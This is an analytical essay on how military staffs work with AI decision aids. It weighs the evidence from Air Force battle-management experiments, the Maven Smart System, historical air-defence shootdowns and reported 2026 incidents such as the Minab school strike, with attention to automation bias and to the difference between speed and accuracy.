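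People also did much of the work behind the best tool's score. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the crews and the developers received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's intentions and spreadsheets of figures on missiles and jammers. The company with the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat some of this work whenever the information changed.

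The crews had a harder time with the briefing. They had an hour for problems outside their normal training, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. Most knew air operations best, and one airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also could not use their usual classified systems and data, so they worked with unclassified substitutes.

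Ohlund raised most of these caveats himself but defended the design, saying he wanted a realistic setting in which operators "have to be stressed" and must decide at once. This answers the objection about stress well, since a crew's performance in calm conditions would poorly predict its performance in an air battle. War also brings unfamiliar problems, but a real command post would probably have electronic warfare specialists and equipment its crew knew well, so the 48% may be too low for such a crew.

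As Breaking Defense notes, the problems and data were new to the software as well as the crews. But the best tool's developers had adapted the briefing to suit their tool, whereas the crews had only read the briefing.

Unfamiliar problems also make the software harder to check. Cropsey hoped to avoid this difficulty by keeping the uses narrow. But crews most need help with these problems, so the Air Force has good reason to include them in its tests. It would learn more by giving the crews some plans with known faults and counting how many of the faults they found.

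Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 battle-management decisions. If each decision took a crew 19 minutes, all 13 would take just over four hours, and cutting one to a single minute would save about 7% of that time. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that he expected them to become parts of a larger system, not replacements for planners.

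The 97% is weak evidence that developers had fixed the subtle errors of DASH 2, because DASH 3 was not a good test of that. Ohlund said the organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan to fire an infrared-guided weapon through cloud can fail without containing any. The simulation also did not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that weather was a key focus of the event, while Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary one.

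SIGNAL Media also reports that British and Canadian operators took turns in the same seats as the Americans. The Air Force's 48% figure covers the crews as a whole, so readers cannot tell from it whether performance differed by operators' country or experience.

### Linking the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three functions in MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommends what to do about a target, another ranks the weapons that could do it, and a third adds the support that the chosen weapon needs. The three tools in each simulation came from different teams, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Four allied countries observed.

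Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, an order to deal with a particular problem. With the software, they completed five or six in about the same time. This is one participant's estimate after a week of practice, and it measures the amount of work the team did, not its quality. Sochia described the software's options as accurate, but the Air Force has not published an error rate.

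In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and early trends showed much faster decisions. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in MASH, told Henley that the number and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week. She credited the developers' quick response to feedback, although the crews also had more practice by then.

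Linking tools can let an error in one carry over into the next, a risk that the earlier events could not test. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole sequence is right 91% of the time. If each is right 85% of the time, that figure falls to 61%. A crew can check the result at every stage, but this uses up some of the time the software saves.

The crews saw the same screens whichever company's software was running. Frost said this made the tools easier to use, which is probably true, but it could also make it harder for a crew to learn which tool to distrust. In the naval game by Parakh and Feigh, players with two AI advisers seemed to blame the wrong one for bad results, even though they could see which adviser was which.

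### Twenty people instead of two thousand

In the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps practises finding targets, checking that they are lawful, assigning them to units and firing at them. The corps uses the Maven Smart System, which applies image recognition to satellite and other sensor data, and passes each proposed strike along the chain of command for approval. Some exercises are simulations, while others use live rounds against practice targets.

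In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

This result concerns staffing and throughput, meaning how many targets a cell can process in a given time. The study does not report how many targets either cell identified correctly, so it does not show whether the newer cell was more or less accurate than its predecessor. Probasco set out to explain how the Army and its contractors developed the software, and drew mainly on interviews and a visit to one exercise.

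AI may also explain only part of the difference. Maven gave the corps easy access to satellite images and replaced a manual approval process with a digital one. Ordinary software could have provided some of this benefit. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who was trying to hide, while the corps was in an exercise. Comparing the corps with a present-day cell that had the same images and digital approvals, but no image recognition, would come closer to measuring what the AI added.

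Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious mistake, but it leaves little time to ask for another sensor pass or call a unit in the area.

The soldiers caught one fault in the software when they noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. A smaller staff can still catch such faults if its members know what good output looks like and have time to examine it.

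Others now use the DASH 3 figures to argue for smaller headquarters. Richards and Arrington mention the prepared data and the short development time, but still conclude that software can take over much of the gathering and summarising of information. They would leave coordinating this work and taking responsibility for it largely to people. They also warn that a small staff may cope badly if it loses its network or a key officer in a crisis. A cell of 20 that lost its software could hardly do by hand what the larger cell did in 2003. Richards and Arrington propose testing the idea in one headquarters, which would be a better basis for cutting staff than a two-week experiment on one kind of decision.

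### Workload and awareness

The Air Force has collected data that could help show whether AI improves awareness. During DASH 2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force's research laboratory, recorded the crews' performance, their workload and how they worked with the software. The Department of War says the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions and keep people central to them, but its account gives no workload scores.

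The same is true of a further DASH event in July 2026. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Frost says a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". This is a claim about workload, and Henley reports no figures to support it. None of these official accounts describes freezing the simulation to ask crews what was happening. Battle managers have said the tools helped them understand more and consider more options, but people can feel better informed even when they are missing more.

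In June 2025, the same squadron ran an experiment at Nellis Air Force Base that came closer to the right comparison. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) reports that the organisers compared courses of action recommended by an application in Maven with plans that targeting teams had made without it. They deliberately prioritised the accuracy of the recommendations over their number. They did not also score plans that teams made with the application's help, which would have been the third arm of the comparison.

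Henley gives no scores but says that the differences between the two sets of plans highlighted complementary strengths, such as human intuition and experience. The differences show human strengths only if people tend to be right when they disagree with the software. The organisers could test this by having experts rate the plans in those cases without knowing which came from the software.

The crews in these exercises may also have been unusually alert. In MASH, their job was to look for faults in the software's reasoning, and the developers sat behind them to hear about any they found. Two weeks is too short for complacency or skill loss to show, so an exercise could make the software look safer than it would be in routine use.

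This will matter more if crews hand over more of the work. Ohlund distinguishes a person "in the loop", who helps create a decision, from one "on the loop", who makes some final decisions after the computer has produced and sorted all the recommendations. SIGNAL Media reports that the Air Force is beginning to explore the second arrangement. In laboratory experiments, people who left more of the task to a machine tended to do worse when they had to take over from it. The Air Force could test how well crews cope by switching the software off without warning during a late run.

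The Air Force uses these exercises to decide what software to ask companies for, not to settle these questions. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the host squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that his squadron goes into a test to discover new things, whereas other people go in "expecting to pass". When choosing what to ask for, it is useful to know that programmers can write a promising tool in two weeks and that the tool will fail without weather data.

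The Air Force could learn more about human-AI teams without changing the exercises much. In the July 2026 event, the laboratory's software tracked both the unaided runs and the runs with companies' tools, and showed the crews how each had gone. If it also saved each tool's top recommendation for every problem, experts could score those recommendations and the choices of unaided and aided crews by the same standard. Scoring may become harder, though, because Ohlund wants future crews to face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

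## What reports from combat show

Combat tests human-AI teams against a real enemy, but nobody controls the conditions and armed forces publish little about the results. Most of the detailed public accounts concern failures. In one well-documented air defence case, a crew misread correct data, and in another, operators accepted an incorrect classification.

### A crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps classify them and can guide missiles towards them. The crew was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether the plane was a threat.

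The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer. Crowe describes two errors in what the crew told the captain. One crew member picked up a military transponder signal, possibly from another aircraft near the airfield, and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. Another reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire.

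In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew did not register this. The West Point study, which Kahn also co-wrote, gives a similar account. Crowe contradicts this account in his review, writing that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and that its sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. Aegis did get the altitude right.

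The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis had not made a correct identification for the crew to reject. The crew misread a number, which is a failure of perception, the first level of situational awareness. Training them to trust the system more would not have helped, since they believed they were reporting what it showed.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, puts much of the blame for the shootdown on the Aegis display. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during the battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had used similar systems in the Vietnam War and argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding this information. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended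 looking into the change.

There are other explanations for the misreading. The crew may have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance from the ship for its altitude. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen a descending aircraft. The original investigations favoured a psychological explanation, that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the evidence to fit that expectation.

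Three other crew members also believed the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Crowe doubted that correct information would have changed the outcome. He argued that the captain would still have had to treat the unidentified aircraft as hostile because it was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. This is plausible, but Crowe was defending a subordinate, and his first public account had been badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

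### Crews that trusted a wrong classification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery destroyed it, killing both crew members. About ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

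The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The system for recognising friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. According to a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing*, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

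Even a rare error was dangerous because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. In the first 30 days of the war, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software recognised every missile but mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would then give nine correct warnings and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong.

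The crews' trust in the software worked well against real missiles. Patriot engaged all nine, certainly or probably destroyed every one, and suffered no damage from them. The Defense Science Board objected that this way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

Human approval was not enough to prevent the shootdowns. Breaking Defense reports that the second one happened after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in charge. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. This fits the definition of automation bias, although it is hard to know what a better-trained crew would have done with a minute to decide.

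The crews also had little to check the software against. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft did not share information reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". A person who sees only the software's classification can add little to it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the loss of the Tornado, but that other safeguards might have prevented it if they had worked.

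The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. That is a terrible error rate per engagement, but it amounts to two errors in 41,000 sorties. The rate per engagement is more useful to an operator deciding whether to believe a warning, while a pilot deciding whether to fly needs the rate per sortie.

### Two ways to train a crew

Aegis and Patriot can both run at several levels of automation, from manual identification to firing on their own unless someone stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Navy and the Army prepared people to use these systems.

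| | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying aircraft | Several qualified sailors take part, and can do it by hand even in automatic modes | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default |
| Training | Taught crews that equipment may fail and to seek other evidence | Relied on rote drills and taught crews to trust the software |
| Failure | Crew misread correct altitude data | Crews accepted wrong classifications |

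Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can make automation bias more or less likely, and that neither approach prevents every accident. The Patriot case supports the first point well, but the Aegis case is weaker evidence because the training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown by the Vincennes. The Navy may have written some of the manual's warnings in response.

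The two services also faced different problems. A ballistic missile leaves very little time for discussion, which gave the Army a good reason to prefer automatic operation. The comparison can't separate the effects of training from the effects of the threat, the software and the display.

Kahn and colleagues partly attribute the Army's trust in Patriot to its success in the 1991 Gulf War. But Patriot also failed in that war to intercept a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks, as *Machine Failing* recounts. A timing error in its software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they had not expected crews to leave the computer on for so long. The crew would not easily have found this fault, even by paying close attention.

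### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces planned it with the Maven Smart System, the software that the Army had used in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes its main functions:

- fusing data: it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield;
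- proposing targets: it could list possible targets by type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance;
- matching units to targets: it identified the friendly unit best placed to strike and drafted a plan that covered the direction of attack and the munitions.

After a strike, it could also review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders previously needed eight or nine systems for this work.

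Accounts differ on what the language model in Maven did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scanned and summarised documents, while Maven as a whole could suggest targets. The difference matters because errors in a summary and errors in a ranking need different checks. Klare reports that the Pentagon had barred Anthropic by May and turned to other companies, so the record of the first weeks may not apply to the system crews used later.

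AI-supported targeting reached a new scale in the Iran war. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, which Airwars describes as the first strikes that the US military publicly linked to Maven. In Iran, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes. Albergotti says Maven cut hours or days of planning work down to minutes.

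These gains, like those of the corps that matched a cell of 2,000 with 20 people, are in speed and volume. Nobody has published a comparison with a staff that planned the same campaign without Maven, and the number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster", but the public evidence supports only the claim about speed. The White House said that every target was a legitimate military one, while Klare notes that news organisations reported that civilian facilities had been destroyed.

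The only public accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The data don't show how accurate analysts and Maven are when they work together, and the software has changed since.

Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that people may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces. Feldstein's criticism of the strategy is fair, but the course of the war is a poor test of the targeting, because a staff can choose every target correctly even if the government's strategy is wrong.

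### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the sequence comes from satellite images and from officials speaking to journalists:

1. The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, and the school gained its own entrances and a sports field, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.
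2. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military.
3. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, says that the note never reached commanders and that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.
4. Before the strike, the software for developing targets displayed warnings that old intelligence needed checking again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three sources who spoke to CNN.
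5. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July.
6. Central Command officers produced coordinates from the old data, reportedly without comparing it with recent images. Three missiles then hit the school compound during morning lessons.

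The number of deaths is also uncertain. Just Security reports that at least 165 children, teachers and parents died. Cohen writes that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The official database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. US doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for this strike.

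More human review might not have helped. Just Security points out that a military lawyer relying on the same outdated label would have had no reason to object. Reviewers could have found the error only by checking a different source, and a recent satellite image or an internet search would have been enough.

### People, AI or both?

In March, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built over decades, whereas the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. Officials also told the New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

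A different account appeared in September, when Bloomberg described the findings of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises that account, in which officials familiar with the inquiry listed four failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

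These accounts do not necessarily conflict. People could have put the wrong label in the database years earlier, and Maven could have turned it into a recommendation that officers accepted too readily. Petraeus's view also allows for automation bias, since that is an error by the person who makes the decision. The September account deserves more weight on the inquiry's findings because its sources knew them, but those sources are anonymous officials describing a document that outsiders cannot read.

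It is harder to establish whether AI made the strike more likely. If the school was already on an approved list, planners might have struck it without Maven. AI could still have contributed by making an old entry look freshly analysed, a possibility Just Security raises, or by letting commanders attack so many targets at once that nobody had time to recheck them. In the second case, the software could have made the mistake more likely even while working correctly.

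The reported warnings make automation bias a less certain explanation. If CNN's sources are right, software correctly flagged the information as old, and commanders overrode the warnings to save time. The same staff may therefore have accepted a bad recommendation from one part of the system and ignored a correct warning from another. Both choices sped up the campaign, so pressure for speed may explain them better than any general attitude toward machines.

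The military's own review was slow. Cohen reports that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence assessment that normally follows a notable strike. One US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that assessment. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. But Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see the interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes could have learned from them.

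### What changed afterwards

Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, also changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

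Whether these changes work will depend on which sources the AI checks targets against. Rereading the same database will return the same label, but a program that compares each target with recent images, public maps and business listings could have found this school. Some targeting experts have proposed this kind of automatic comparison, with a person examining anything that looks wrong.

A better warning is also of little use if commanders can bypass it, as they reportedly did in February. A stricter rule would take a flagged target off the list until someone had resolved the warning. The delay could be modest for fixed targets. If the software flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to check, ten analysts could finish in five hours. But half an hour may be too long for a missile launcher that is about to move.

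AI checks could also give officers a new reason to be complacent. In the laboratory, people checked less when an aid was usually right, and officers may feel that they don't need to check a target that software has already verified.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a near miss from the same war. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe how US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report, circulated in the spring, stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

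US officials called off an operation to board a Chinese ship after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air. The "entirely false" report "almost started a war", said one of the four anonymous sources CNN relied on.

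The public accounts leave out how the analyst used the chatbot and how the error was discovered. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That explanation is likely but not certain, because the analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it or may have checked it against a source that was also wrong.

How officials caught the mistake matters even more, because it determines whether the case supports the claim that people catch AI's mistakes. The case would support that claim if a second analyst found the mistake while routinely examining the evidence, but if an unrelated report happened to arrive in time, the case would show that human review had failed and the military was lucky.

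The error also entered early, through an analyst's report that stood between the chatbot and the officers planning the operation. Battle managers using the match-effectors tools can plainly see that a recommendation comes from software, but these officers may not have known that AI had contributed to the report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to explain where their information came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about the source. If analysts marked which statements in a report came from a chatbot, the next reader would at least know what to check.

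### Lavender

The most disputed case is Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. Keating summarises an investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which reported that early in the war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The Israeli military rejected this description, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

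Officers may have made only cursory checks even though the rules required independent ones, so the military's reply does not settle what they did. The reporting does not establish how common cursory checks were. It also contrasts with the survey experiments, in which Israeli military personnel were more reluctant to approve a strike when the information came from AI. People may be more cautious in an experiment than after weeks of approving targets under pressure, but the experiments and the reporting also cover different people and systems.

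### Why incidents cannot give an error rate

Incidents are good evidence of how a failure can happen. The Patriot shootdowns show that a person with the power to stop an attack can still approve a mistaken one. If the accounts of Minab are accurate, they show that a correct observation can remain for years in a tool that nobody consults. One such case is enough reason for a designer to fix the problem.

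Reports from combat are poor evidence of how often failures happen. Armed forces classify most of their successes, and a strike that hits the right target rarely leads to an investigation. Small errors may also go unnoticed, while a missile that hits a school draws attention from around the world. The public would probably not know about the Chinese ship if four people had not spoken to CNN.

Some successes do become famous. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of a US missile attack was false. This case is as unrepresentative as the disasters, because people remember it for how much was at stake.

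Even a complete count of mistakes would not show whether AI had made decisions worse, because the count also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose a staff without AI strikes 100 targets and gets 1% of them wrong, while a staff with AI strikes 1,000 and gets 0.5% wrong. The staff with AI makes better decisions but hits five wrong targets instead of one, so the people living near those targets are in more danger.

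Staffs also make these mistakes without modern AI. Just Security notes that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. Lawfare cites an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan in which US forces misidentified their targets and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lawfare also argues that the central problem at Minab was the Pentagon's conduct, not the presence of AI. These cases show that removing AI would not remove the risk, but they cannot show whether staffs make fewer errors per strike with AI or without it.

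*Machine Failing* argues that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining a system's design because their members do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. An inquiry can therefore blame the operator for an error that the display made likely. By contrast, companies and commanders are tempted to blame each other's part of the system.

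The US military could learn much more from records it already has. Analysts could recheck the targets in a random sample of strikes, including apparently successful ones, using information the original staff did not use. If they examined 300 and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%. To find out whether AI had helped, they could give old target files, some with known errors, to staffs with and without Maven, and record Maven's own recommendations.
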